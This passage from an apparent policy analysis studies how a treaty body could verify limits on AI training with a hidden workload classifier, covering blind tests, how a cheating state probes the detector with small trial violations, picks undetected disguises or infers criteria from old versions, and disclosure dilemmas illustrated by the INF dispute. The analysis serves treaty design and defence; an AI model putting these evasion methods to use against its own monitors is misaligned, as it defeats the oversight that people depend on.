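2. It picks sites and times at random, and gives the treaty's members a sealed copy of the plan.
3. The inspector runs its classifier as usual and reports its alarms, without knowing which workloads are tests.
4. The neutral party opens the plan and publishes how many violations the classifier caught and how many lawful workloads it flagged.

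The lawful workloads are essential because, without them, a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The sealed plan prevents the neutral party from dropping embarrassing results.

There are precedents outside AI. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, sends laboratories samples with undisclosed contents and relies on those that identify the chemicals correctly. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried banned items past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The result revealed little about how the screening worked, but it showed that the screening was weaker than many passengers had probably believed. In insurance, Lang and Wambach mention that an industry association or another third party could verify how many claims an insurer audits,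 but few insurers do this.

A test needs enough violations to be convincing. A detector with a true detection rate of two in three would catch at least 9 out of 10 violations in about 10 per cent of tests, and at least 18 out of 20 in less than 2 per cent. The neutral party must also publish every test. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few facts, and the salesman chooses the most favourable ones. A weak detector with a rate of 0.3 has only a 3 per cent chance of catching at least four violations out of five. If the inspector likewise ran 20 such tests and published only the best, the chance of publishing a result this good would be 46 per cent.

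A short test, which a weak detector sometimes passes, can deter more cheating than an exact test if the inspector agrees to it before learning how good its detector is. The table shows how often an averaging inspectee would comply.

| Test | Chance of a strong detector 20% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Exact proof of the rate | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| One hidden violation, result published | 0% | 60% | 72% |
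| Two hidden violations, publishing only whether the detector caught at least one | 0% | 75% | 85% |

If a test uses two hidden violations and the detector is equally likely to be strong or weak, a third of the detectors that pass are weak. The inspectee still complies, because it expects an average detection rate of 0.696 after a pass. This works the same way as the exaggerated parking warnings in section 2 and is just as fragile, since a state with a deterrence threshold of 0.7 would cheat after every result. Long tests are safer for a treaty that has to deter all its members, and they also keep up the pressure to improve a weak detector.

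Once such a test is available, an inspector can no longer explain its silence by saying it has no results. Strong inspectors will volunteer, so a refusal will look like weakness. Holmes adds a practical reason to accept the test. People who can never practise with a secret weapon may use it badly in action, and the staff of a secret detector could have the same problem.

Even a long and honest test covers only the disguises that the neutral party thought of. Suppose the test uses three disguises equally often, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of attempts with the first, 90 per cent with the second and 40 per cent with the third. The published score of 75 per cent would deter a state that did not know which disguise worked best, but an informed evader would use the third and expect to gain 0.8. If the neutral party published a separate score for each disguise, it would tell every state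 which one to use. It could publish the lowest score without naming the disguise, but states would then know that a good disguise existed and might look for it.

The score also applies only to the version of the classifier that was tested. Retraining may make the classifier better at detecting some disguises and worse at detecting others, so the neutral party would have to repeat the test after each major change. A realistic test of a large training run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so the neutral party would probably use smaller runs, and the classifier may do better or worse on the large runs that the treaty is about.

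If the neutral party ran the tests in a state's data centres, that state might learn which disguises had escaped detection. The neutral party could avoid this by using its own data centre, but the inspector might then guess that alarms from that site were tests.

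## Probing: how a cheater learns a hidden rate

An inspectee can learn about a hidden detection rate by probing, which means committing a small violation, or one it could pass off as a mistake, and seeing whether anything happens. A single probe can be enough to expose an inspector's bluff.

### What one trial reveals

The inspector in section 6 has a detector that catches either 90 or 30 per cent of violations. A state that gives the strong detector a 70 per cent chance expects 72 per cent of violations to be caught. It complies because cheating would lower its payoff by 0.16 on average.

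Suppose the state first carries out one small trial, and nobody reacts. A strong detector misses one violation in ten, and a weak one misses seven in ten. In 100 such situations, 70 have a strong detector and 30 a weak one, so the trial would go unpunished 7 times against a strong detector and 21 times against a weak one. The chance that the detector is strong is now 7 in 28, or 25 per cent. The believed rate falls to 0.45, and a full violation brings 0.65 on average, so the state is no longer deterred.

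The state still has to decide whether the trial is worth the risk. It expects the trial to go unpunished 28 per cent of the time, and it then gains 0.65 by cheating. In the other 72 per cent it pays a penalty t for the trial and gives up. The trial is worthwhile if

0.28 × 0.65 > 0.72 × t,

so t has to be below 0.25, about a quarter of the full penalty of 1.

This assumes that the trial brings no gain of its own and that being caught ends the attempt. If an undetected trial brought a gain of 0.1, the limit on t would rise to 0.29. The second assumption makes no difference here, because after a detected trial the state would believe the detector is strong with probability 87.5 per cent, and the state would give up anyway.

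The calculation also assumes that the trial is as easy to detect as the real violation, but a small trial may be harder to detect. If a strong detector caught only 50 per cent of trials and a weak one 20 per cent, an unpunished trial would lower the state's belief that the detector is strong only to 59 per cent. The believed detection rate for the real violation would then be 0.656, barely below the deterrence threshold, and the trial would be worthwhile only if its penalty were below 0.05.

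A better reputation protects the inspector mainly by making a trial not worth the risk. Each unpunished trial divides the odds that the detector is strong by seven, so even a state that starts out 99 per cent sure it is strong would cheat after three. But that state would expect the inspector to catch it long before then. The table shows the best number of trials for a state that gives up as soon as the inspector catches it, and the highest penalty per trial at which probing is still worthwhile.

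| Belief that the detector is strong | Believed detection rate | Best number of trials | Probing pays if the penalty is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.72 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 0.87 | 2 | 0.02 |

Probing also hurts an inspector whose detector is strong. Even a strong detector misses one trial in ten, and the state then cheats because it wrongly believes the detector is probably weak. In the first example, a quarter of the states that went ahead after an unpunished trial would make this mistake. They would lose 0.7 on average, but the inspector would still face a violation instead of none.

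### Ruling out a small risk

The state in this example needs little evidence, because it is willing to cheat if the detection rate is anywhere below 2/3. Three undetected trials in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time if the rate were 2/3 or higher, so they rule out such a rate at 95 per cent confidence.

The cautious state from section 3, which cheats only if it is almost certain to escape, has a much harder task. If it wants to rule out a detection rate of 5 per cent with the same confidence, it needs n undetected trials, where

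0.95^n < 0.05.

The smallest such n is 59. If the classifier examines the data centre once a week, the trials take more than a year. The inspector may also catch the state testing. Even if the state disguises its trials so well that each has only a 1 per cent chance of detection, the chance of at least one detection in 59 trials is 45 per cent.

A cheater can therefore easily find out by probing that a detector is poor, but it is hard to find out that one is nearly useless. Probing helps bold states most, which is bad for a treaty because they are also the hardest to deter.

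### Do offenders learn like this?

Real offenders seem to adjust their beliefs in the same direction as the state in our example, but by less after each experience. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) summarises a study that followed 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years. Offenders who committed crimes without being arrested came to think detection less likely. Offenders who were arrested raised their estimate by only about 5 per cent if they had committed one crime, and by less if they had committed several. In our example, one detected trial raises the state's believed rate by 15 per cent and one undetected trial lowers it by 38 per cent.

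The difference arises partly because the detector in the example is either very good or very bad, so one result is very informative, whereas most offenders can imagine many rates in between. Experience also makes people revise their estimates less. Loughran and colleagues report that offenders far along in their criminal careers hardly changed their estimates at all. They also found that an arrest for theft changed what offenders believed about theft, but not about assault. A state would have even better reason to keep such lessons separate, because a classifier may catch one disguise and miss another (section 5), so a trial with one disguise reveals little about others.

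### Checkpoints in Rajasthan

The best field evidence on how people learn about enforcement comes from a campaign against drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, worked with the state's police in 2010 and 2011 to randomly assign 223 police stations to different policies. Some stations held checkpoints only at the place where the local police chief thought they would catch the most drunk drivers. Others rotated them at random among the three best places, and a control group held none. The researchers also varied the number of checkpoints from one to three a week and the length of the campaign from one to three months.

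Drivers had almost no earlier experience of checkpoints to learn from. Surveyors visited the control stations on 925 nights and saw a checkpoint on only seven of those nights.

During the campaign and the three months after it, night accidents fell by 17 per cent and deaths by 25 per cent across all the stations with checkpoints, compared with the control group. (The paper's abstract gives these figures for rotating checkpoints alone, but its detailed results give them for rotating and fixed checkpoints together.) Most of the benefit came from the rotating checkpoints, where night accidents fell by 35 per cent and deaths by 36 per cent, although the fall in deaths was only marginally significant. Fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects, which were not statistically significant.

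The number of drunk drivers caught suggests why. At fixed checkpoints, police caught fewer per night the more often they ran the checkpoints, while at rotating ones frequency made no such difference. Drivers seem to have learned which road to avoid when the checkpoint was fixed, but couldn't do this when it rotated.

A last round of checks tested this more directly. The week after the campaign, the police set up one checkpoint at the second-best place in each area, including the control areas. Where the checkpoints had rotated, they caught 63 per cent fewer drunk drivers than in the control areas. Where the checkpoints had been fixed, they caught 32 per cent fewer, even though they had never checked this second road before. That effect lasted about 39 days. Only 60 per cent of the stations carried out the last check, but the researchers found no sign that this distorted the comparison.

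To explain the pattern, Banerjee and colleagues used a bandit model, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds must choose between playing the one that looks best and trying another to learn more about it. Similarly, each driver can stay at home or drive drunk on one of three roads, and learns about police activity only by driving. The researchers then estimated which beliefs would best account for the arrests and accidents.

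According to the estimates, drivers at first expected any crackdown to end within days. They put the chance of meeting a checkpoint during a crackdown at 14.5 per cent on the first road, 11.9 per cent on the second and 6.2 per cent on the third. They changed their minds about the first and third roads almost at once, though the estimates of this speed are imprecise. On the second road, they acted as if they already had about eight nights of experience. With fixed checkpoints, drunk drivers therefore soon tried the third road, found no police and went back to it, but never tried the second.

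The hidden rate deterred drivers on the second road, but the third shows how easily that effect disappears. Neither road had police. The difference was that drivers on the third road thought it worth taking a chance.

Banerjee and colleagues also used the model to look for the best way to allocate 20 checkpoints over 120 days. Given the drivers' actual beliefs, the best campaign would spread the checkpoints over 100 days and three roads, and would reduce drunk driving by 67 per cent, or by 72 per cent if it were announced at the start. If drivers already knew how the police usually conducted their campaigns, a 20-day campaign with 90 per cent of the checkpoints on the main road would reduce drunk driving by 97 per cent. Drivers who saw one checkpoint would then know that a campaign of known length had begun, and would gain nothing by experimenting. Nobody has tried these policies, and the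 third depends heavily on the assumption that drivers know the police strategy accurately.

Unlike a government under a treaty, drivers in the trial had no low-risk way to probe, because testing a road meant committing the full offence and risking the full fine. The researchers also found no evidence that drivers warned each other, which would have shown up as a sharp drop in arrests just after a checkpoint. A government's analysts, by contrast, would record and share what each probe revealed.

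### Decay after a crackdown

If people learn from undetected violations, the effect of new enforcement should fade even while the enforcement continues. In 1990 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 police crackdowns. Here a crackdown is any sudden increase in police presence or threatened punishment, not the deliberately uneven policing of section 2. Fifteen of the 18 appeared to reduce offending at first, but in most of the long ones the effect soon began to fade, sometimes even though the police presence continued or the sanctions became harsher. In five cases with data from afterwards, some deterrence remained after the crackdown ended, and in two of these the remaining deterrence lasted longer than the crackdown had.

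Sorg, Haberman and colleagues (2013), in *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots*, describe Sherman's explanation. When a crackdown begins, offenders overestimate the chance of being caught. Over time, some of them notice their mistake and start offending again. When the crackdown ends, offenders need time to notice that too, so the deterrent effect fades slowly. Sherman concluded that police should keep crackdowns short and move them at random from place to place. This would preserve the initial deterrence and its slow fading without continuing a crackdown after offenders have started to adapt.

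Sorg and colleagues looked for both kinds of decay in an experiment in Philadelphia, where 240 new officers patrolled violent areas on foot in summer 2009. The deterrent effect declined during the experiment in areas patrolled for 22 weeks, but not in those patrolled for 12. This fits the first half of Sherman's account, but neither group of areas kept any benefit after the patrols ended, which counts against the second half.

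Deterrence may decay because offenders learn, but also because police tend to ease off after the first weeks. In either case, a treaty body should expect a new classifier to deter more in its first year than in its third. The inspector's first-year record will also be hard to interpret, because an absence of violations may mean only that nobody has attempted a trial violation yet.

### Punishing the trial

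An inspector can deter probing by punishing small breaches heavily. With the usual payoffs, if a state thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the detector is strong, the penalty for a detected trial has to exceed 0.25. If the state can pass off half of its detected trials as accidents, the penalty for the rest has to exceed 0.51.

Some of the harm falls on lawful operators through false alarms, though a penalty of this size raises the deterrence threshold only slightly, as in section 1. The harm to honest reporting could be worse, because an operator that breaks a minor rule by mistake will hide the mistake if it expects a severe penalty. And if a small breach is punished as severely as a large one, a state that has already committed the small one has no reason to avoid the large one.

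Evidence on drivers suggests that a reliable response matters more than a harsh one. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (2020) tracked more than a million cars past Czech speed cameras. After a ticket, the share of a car's trips above the speed limit fell by a third, and offences that would bring another ticket fell by 70 per cent, while a higher fine added little. Loughran and colleagues likewise found no meaningful drop in reoffending when young offenders were punished more harshly. But these studies concern people who have already been caught, whereas the penalty for a trial has to deter a state before it runs one.

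An inspector could also do the opposite and announce that it never reacts to small breaches. A state would then have to risk a large breach to learn anything. The Czech authority did something like this when it issued no tickets to drivers less than 14 km/h over the limit. But this makes the rule looser than it looks. On those roads 13.5 per cent of trips exceeded the limit, but only 0.3 per cent led to a ticket.

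### Delaying the response

A probe is informative only because the state can tell whether the inspector detected it. If the inspector delays its response to an alarm, the state can't yet distinguish a detected probe from an undetected one. The inspector doesn't have to delay every response. In the running example, the state's belief stays high enough to deter cheating if the inspector responds at once to fewer than about 47 per cent of its alarms, chosen at random, and to the rest later.

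The inspector has to announce this policy beforehand. Otherwise, a state that expects an immediate response to every alarm will take silence as proof that the detector missed its trial, and will cheat. Even a strong inspector would then provoke the violation it wanted to prevent.

Silence also leaves breaches unpunished for a time, and a real violation may continue while the inspector says nothing. The usual payoffs assume that a punished cheater keeps none of its gain. If it keeps an amount k because the response comes late, cheating brings

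2 − (3 − k)p,

and the deterrence threshold rises from 2/3 to 2 / (3 − k). With a believed rate of 0.72, deterrence fails as soon as k is above 0.22, one ninth of the gain from an undetected violation. If the benefit of a forbidden training run built up evenly over 20 weeks, the inspector could stay silent for little more than two weeks. But a state can simply wait two weeks after its trial to see whether a penalty arrives, so a delay this short hardly protects the detection rate. Silence works best after trials that are too small to do harm themselves, provided the inspector can tell them from the start of a real run.

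Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, used the same Czech cameras to measure the effect of delay on its own. Administrative problems at first held up some tickets for as long as three months. Later the researchers had software randomly choose which tickets went out within four days and which took a few weeks. Drivers reduced their speeding by the same amount after a late ticket as after a prompt one, contrary to the predictions of the economists and criminologists whom Dušek and Traxler surveyed. But they kept speeding until the ticket came. Drivers were also 7 to 9 per cent less likely to pay the fine on time if the authority took four weeks or more to send the ticket. Dušek and Traxler think that late tickets made enforcement look badly organised, so drivers worried less about the consequences of not paying.

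The drivers did not know about the delays in advance and were not testing the cameras, so the study measures the harm from delay but not how well delay protects against probing. Its finding on payment should still concern a treaty body, which depends on governments taking its demands seriously.

### Changing the criteria

What a state learns from a trial applies only to the detector that it tested. If the inspector might replace its classifier before the real violation, the state has to allow for that. Suppose that the replacement is as likely to be strong as the state thought at first, and that the inspector makes the change with probability c. After one unpunished trial the believed rate is

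0.45 × (1 − c) + 0.72 × c,

which reaches 2/3 only if c is above 80 per cent. Occasional updates therefore don't restore deterrence against a bold state. They have to be almost certain to come between the trial and the violation.

Regular changes to the classifier are more effective against a cautious state because they restart its count of undetected trials. If the inspector checks weekly and changes the classifier every 13 weeks, the state can collect at most 13 undetected trials between changes, enough to rule out only detection rates above about 21 per cent. It would need 59 to rule out rates above 5 per cent.

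Each change also has drawbacks for the inspector. A neutral party has to repeat the blind test described in section 6, and operators have to relearn which lawful workloads are safe. If a new version differs from the last only in small details, it may have the same blind spots, and the cheater's old trials would then still be a good guide.

### Inferring a classifier from earlier ones

A hidden classifier that changes over time is the subject of Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* They extend the research on people who adapt to a rule, which section 5 described, to a decision maker that judges one person after another and learns from its mistakes. "Online" here means only that the cases arrive in sequence. In each round the following happens:

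1. The decision maker chooses a classifier.
2. A person arrives and may change their data, within limits, in order to pass.
3. The decision maker judges the changed data, then learns whether the person deserved to pass.

In the usual version, the person sees the current classifier before changing anything. In the new version, the person sees only the earlier classifiers and responds to a weighted average of them, with more weight on recent ones. College applicants do something like this when they look up the scores a university required in past years.

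A classifier's weight is multiplied by a number γ between 0 and 1 for each round further back, so a high γ means a long memory. With γ = 0.9 and a long history, a newly introduced classifier has only 10 per cent of the weight after its first round. It takes seven rounds to outweigh all the older ones together, and in the meantime people are still adapting to rules that no longer apply.

Shao and colleagues compare bounds on the number of mistakes the decision maker can be forced to make. They prove that hiding the current classifier can raise the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 for γ = 0.5 and 10 for γ = 0.9. In other conditions it rises by a factor equal to the largest number of different starting points from which people can end up with the same data. This is because people with a mistaken idea of the rule may change their data even when it can't help them, and the decision maker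 then can't tell which of the possible starting points it has misjudged. They also give a method whose mistakes stay within roughly the product of the two factors.

These are worst-case results, so they do not imply ten times as many mistakes in practice. They cover only decision makers that do not randomise, and they assume that some rule would judge everyone correctly even after people had adapted to it. The people in the model also see every past classifier exactly. This would be true if an inspector published its retired classifiers to show that it had acted fairly, but not if it kept them secret.

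The model counts false alarms as well as missed violations, and both matter for a treaty. A lawful operator that adapts its workloads to last year's classifier may trigger a false alarm from this year's. A cheater that prepared for last year's classifier will sometimes fail, as in the tests by Rahman and Tajdari, where an evader who knew only the earlier version escaped less often. Hiding the current version would help against that cheater, but the result of Shao and colleagues is a reason not to assume that it helps overall.

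### Learning without a trial

A state can learn about the current classifier without breaking a rule by inferring it from old versions. A state with its own AI industry may not need old versions, because it can build similar classifiers and test them at home, as section 3 noted. It can learn a good deal from these tests if the inspector relies on well-known methods, if the state can observe the same kinds of signal in its own data centres, and if the classifier responds to general features of training rather than peculiarities of the inspector's data. For such a state, all three conditions are likely to hold if the classifier grew out of public research.

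Such a state gives the inspector no trial to punish and no alarm to delay. Changing the criteria helps only if the state can't predict the changes from public knowledge. The state can't work out at home whether anyone acts on the alarms. It may still want one real trial to check its conclusions, but its preparation makes that trial much more likely to succeed.

A state learns less from a trial when it already has solid evidence about the detection rate. Suppose a neutral party has published a blind test in which the classifier caught 18 out of 25 disguised runs, or 72 per cent. A state that added one undetected trial of its own to these results would estimate 18 out of 26, or 69 per cent, and would still comply. It would need three undetected trials in a row to bring its estimate below the threshold, and at a true rate of 72 per cent the chance of that is about 2 per cent. The unproven inspector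 at the start of this section had the same believed rate but lost its deterrent effect after one trial. The published result has this effect only on a state whose disguise resembles those in the test. A state with a new disguise has good reason to trust its own trial more.

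## Accusing a state on undisclosed criteria

When an inspector catches a treaty violation, punishing it is usually up to other governments, which have to believe the alarm and be willing to act on it. As in section 1, the chance of punishment P is the detection probability times the follow-through probability.

Suppose a classifier with secret criteria catches 90 per cent of disguised training runs, but only 60 per cent of its correct alarms lead to a penalty, because governments cannot check them. P is then 0.54, below the threshold of 2/3, and a cheater gains 0.38 on average. Suppose instead that publishing the criteria lets cheaters adapt and lowers detection to 75 per cent, but 95 per cent of correct alarms then lead to a penalty. P is then 0.71, and a cheater loses 0.14 on average.

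These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured follow-through for a treaty on AI training. At these two detection rates, secrecy gives the higher P only if it reduces follow-through by less than a sixth.

### An alarm that outsiders cannot check

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 cases, of which 2 per cent are violations, and catches 90 per cent of the violations. It raises 180 correct alarms. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags the 9,800 lawful cases.

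| False-alarm probability | False alarms | Chance that an accused state is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 95% |
| 1% | 98 | 65% |
| 5% | 490 | 27% |
| 10% | 980 | 16% |

An inspector that knows its false-alarm rate is 1 per cent can be 65 per cent sure that an accused state is guilty. An outsider that suspects the rate is 10 per cent would be only 16 per cent sure, so would be unlikely to vote for sanctions.

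Outsiders have reasons to suspect a high rate. The measured rates in section 5 depend on the test's length and lawful workloads, and an outsider may know neither. An outsider may also distrust the accuser. If it accepts the 1 per cent rate but thinks there is a 9 per cent chance that the accuser would invent an alarm against a rival, it again arrives at about 16 per cent.

A second alarm would raise this outsider's estimate from 16 to 62 per cent if it were independent of the first. But a lawful workload that meets the classifier's criteria for training will trigger an alarm every time, and an outsider that doesn't know those criteria can't tell whether this has happened.

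Governments also start with different suspicions. Even if they all accept the 1 per cent rate, a friend of the accused state that had put the chance of cheating at 0.5 per cent now puts it at 31 per cent, while a rival that had put it at 20 per cent now puts it at 96 per cent. The accused state's friends are therefore the hardest to convince, although their support would add most to the accusation.

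A guilty state can exploit these doubts by calling the accusation a bluff. Here the dispute is over a particular alarm, whereas in section 6 the inspector bluffed about its detector before any violation. An innocent state would say the same, so outsiders learn nothing from a denial.

An innocent state cannot clear itself, because it doesn't know what set off the alarm. It could open the whole data centre to inspectors, but that would expose commercial and military work that has nothing to do with the treaty, so it may reasonably refuse.

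Published criteria would give an accused state something to answer. Suppose that 80 per cent of wrongly accused states could then point to the lawful workload that caused the alarm, and that 10 per cent of guilty states could invent a convincing explanation. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the probability of guilt would be 19 per cent for an accused state that offered such an explanation and 89 per cent for one that could not. The chance to reply protects innocent states and makes guilty ones easier to punish.

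### The dispute over a Russian missile

The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty for more than four years before it explained how. In the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), American officials knew of suspicious Russian tests from 2008, told Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and briefed NATO allies in January 2014. The table shows what they then made public.

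| Date | What the United States made public | What Russia said |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile | It denied this and complained that it had received no details |
| April 2017 | It had given Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved | It still denied any violation |
| November 2017 | The missile's Russian name, 9M729 | The missile existed, but its range was lawful |
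| November 2018 | How Russia had combined two kinds of test | The claims were "fabrications", and a test at maximum range had covered less than 480 km |

In November 2018, Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversaw the American intelligence agencies, explained the accusation that Russia had violated the INF Treaty. The treaty allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to be tested beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher on land. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia first tested the 9M729 to well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then to less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either kind of test could pass as lawful. The accusation depended on both tests using the same missile, and Coats did not say how the agencies knew this.

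While the United States withheld the missile's name, outside experts tried to guess it. They suggested a shorter-range cruise missile, a ballistic missile and a naval missile fired from land. American officials later ruled out the first two.

Russia also asked for evidence. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said the United States had to identify the missile and the particular test launches, and supply objective data showing that the missile's range had exceeded the limit, according to *US provides no objective data on Russia's alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. He said the Americans had not provided such data. In The War Zone's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims*, he also accuses them of asking for the dates of all Russian tests so that they could pick out "dubious" ones.

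An innocent state would have made the same requests. Coats interpreted them as an attempt to find out how the United States had detected the violation. That is also plausible, since a guilty state would want to know. Other governments could not tell which explanation was right, because the two sides had exchanged most of their information in private.

In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach the forbidden range, if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Russia then displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. NATO countries stayed away, and American officials pointed out that a stationary canister could not show how far the missile flew. If Russia had been innocent,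 it would have had great difficulty proving its innocence.

Some European governments did not at first find the evidence for the accusation compelling enough, and the United States needed more than three years to persuade its allies, according to *The INF Treaty* (Kubiak, 2018). BASIC, a nuclear disarmament think tank, wrote during the dispute that the United States had not shared its intelligence. This seems to contradict the reports of NATO briefings from 2014, but both may be right if the briefings contained conclusions without the underlying evidence.

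As late as October 2018, NATO's secretary general said only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment". In November the Dutch government announced that it could "independently confirm" the missile, as The Moscow Times (2018) reported. On 4 December, days after Coats's explanation, NATO's foreign ministers jointly declared that Russia had violated the treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), an American research institute, concluded from this that Europe should not rely only on American intelligence when it debates countermeasures.

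Secrecy was only one reason for the delay. Kubiak also mentions that the European allies were not parties to the treaty, that Russian missiles could already reach them, and that they disagreed about how to deal with Russia. The allies changed their position after both Coats's public explanation and the Dutch confirmation, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

An earlier case suggests that visible evidence does not guarantee a quick result either. In 1983 the United States detected a Soviet radar that appeared to violate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space, although it looked exactly like other Soviet early-warning radars. The Soviets admitted the violation in 1989 and began dismantling the radar in 1990.

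In the INF case Russia never admitted a violation. In December 2015 an American official testified that exposure was keeping Russia from deploying the missile, but Russia evidently deployed it a year later. PONARS Eurasia's *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Resolve the INF Treaty Crisis* argues that without clear public evidence, the strongest American responses risked giving Russia an excuse to abandon the treaty. The United States eventually imposed sanctions on Russian companies and then withdrew, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019. Withdrawal ended limits on American missiles that had benefited Russia. But Coats believed that Russia probably wanted to be free of the treaty too, in which case the heaviest penalty also gave Russia something it wanted.

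### Sharing the evidence in confidence

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study why states so often keep such evidence to themselves. A draft chapter of their *Secrets in Global Governance* describes a "disclosure dilemma". A state that publishes what it knows can get a violator punished, but other states may then adapt and make its sources useless. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but kept quiet. In 1962 it published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the director of the CIA later concluded that the disclosures had damaged its ability to collect intelligence.

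A state may try to avoid the dilemma by publishing its conclusion without the sensitive details. Carnegie and Carson argue that others cannot use the bare conclusion to investigate further, and have reason to distrust it because the accuser usually has a stake in the outcome. According to Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, Germany, Japan and American allies in the Middle East complained publicly about accusations made without details. Sharing the details only with close allies is rarely enough. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, but may need votes from countries such as Ghana and Estonia.

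Their solution is an international body that keeps secrets, which they compare to a bank vault. It works in three stages:

1. A state gives its evidence to a few officials, who store it securely.
2. The body's experts compare the evidence with other sources and judge whether it is sound.
3. The body publishes its conclusion, and perhaps new evidence of its own, without the sensitive details.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They found that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because it relies on comparing periods before and after the reforms. The end of the Cold War, which Carnegie and Carson think made the reforms possible, may also have led some states to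 give up nuclear projects.

A neutral body could examine a workload classifier's secret criteria, measure its false-alarm rate and announce the result. After an alarm, an outsider that had suspected a rate of 10 per cent but fully believed the body's figure of 1 per cent would raise its estimate of guilt from 16 to 65 per cent. If it gave the body only an even chance of being right, its estimate would rise to 25 per cent, because an alarm is much more likely if the body is wrong. It would have to be about 91 per cent sure that the body was right to think guilt more likely than not.

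Such trust is easy to lose. After a graph was leaked to the Associated Press, the Carnegie Endowment (2012) argued that the IAEA's reliance on information from others could seriously compromise its credibility if it did not check the information rigorously and handle it carefully. Secrecy may also fail against the states that matter most. Carnegie and Carson found that leaks were rare in the bodies they studied, but one interviewee said that members expected a few states known for cyber-espionage to have access to some of his organisation's systems. Those states could read the classifier's criteria if they were stored there.

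Confidential sharing also lets each state choose what it shares. Carnegie and Carson expect states to report rivals and protect friends. Suppose the body's own classifier catches half of all violations, and a powerful member's intelligence would reveal half of the rest. With 95 per cent follow-through, P is 0.71 for a rival of that member, which is enough to deter it, but only 0.48 for a friend, which is not.

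### Sealing the criteria in advance

The inspector could instead commit to its criteria before any accusation. It would deposit a digital fingerprint of the classifier and its alarm threshold, like the fingerprints of data-centre records in section 5, and publish the criteria only after an alarm. Everyone could then confirm that the inspector had not invented them to fit the accused state. Governments could also run the classifier on their own lawful workloads to measure its false-alarm rate, and the accused state could explain itself.

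The treaty should allow the inspector only one sealed set of criteria at a time. Otherwise, the inspector could seal many sets and open only the one that happened to flag its target. If it had 50 sets, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of flagging an innocent state, at least one would do so 39 per cent of the time. The readings also need protection, since sealed criteria prove little if the accuser can forge the data. The operator and the inspector could both sign the readings as the instruments record them.

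The bigger problem is that each opening reveals the criteria to every future cheater. If a treaty covers 40 data centres and the inspector judges each of them four times a year, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about 1.6 false alarms a year. The inspector would need a replacement classifier, with different weaknesses, at least that often. A state could also set off an alarm on purpose by running a lawful workload that resembled training, then prove its innocence and read the criteria. This would be less risky than any probe in section 7, because the state would have broken no rule.

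The inspector could avoid this by showing the criteria only to a panel. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recommends something similar for testing how states might evade limits on AI training. For the most sensitive tests, a panel that both sides trust would keep the methods secret but release its conclusions with their uncertainty ranges. Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on the threats to test, and adds that the panel cannot reassure both sides unless both trust it. Cryptography does not remove the need for a trusted panel, because it cannot decide who should judge ambiguous evidence.

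Sealing the criteria works best for rare accusations with serious consequences, when the inspector has a second classifier ready. It reassures outsiders that the accuser did not cheat, but to learn how often the classifier is wrong, they still need either the open criteria or a panel they trust.

### Using the alarm to start an open inspection

The inspector can avoid much of this difficulty by not using the alarm as evidence. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that national intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret cheating, while international bodies have the legitimacy to inspect sites and confirm or disprove an allegation. Inspectors could similarly use a secret alarm to decide where to go, and governments would judge only what the inspectors found there.

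The chance of punishment is then

P = detection probability × chance that the inspection confirms the violation × follow-through on open evidence.

With 90 per cent detection and 95 per cent follow-through, inspections have to confirm at least 78 per cent of violations for P to reach 2/3. If they confirm only 60 per cent, P is 0.51, no higher than when a state is accused on secret criteria.

An innocent state gains most from this arrangement, because an inspection can clear it. False alarms still matter. With the figures above and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about a third of these inspections would go to lawful sites. At a rate of 10 per cent, more than four in five would, and operators would soon object.

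An inspection may also lead a guilty state to guess that the classifier has recognised its disguise. The inspector can make that guess less certain by adding random visits. If ten random visits take place for every one that follows an alarm, a visit is only weak evidence of an alarm.

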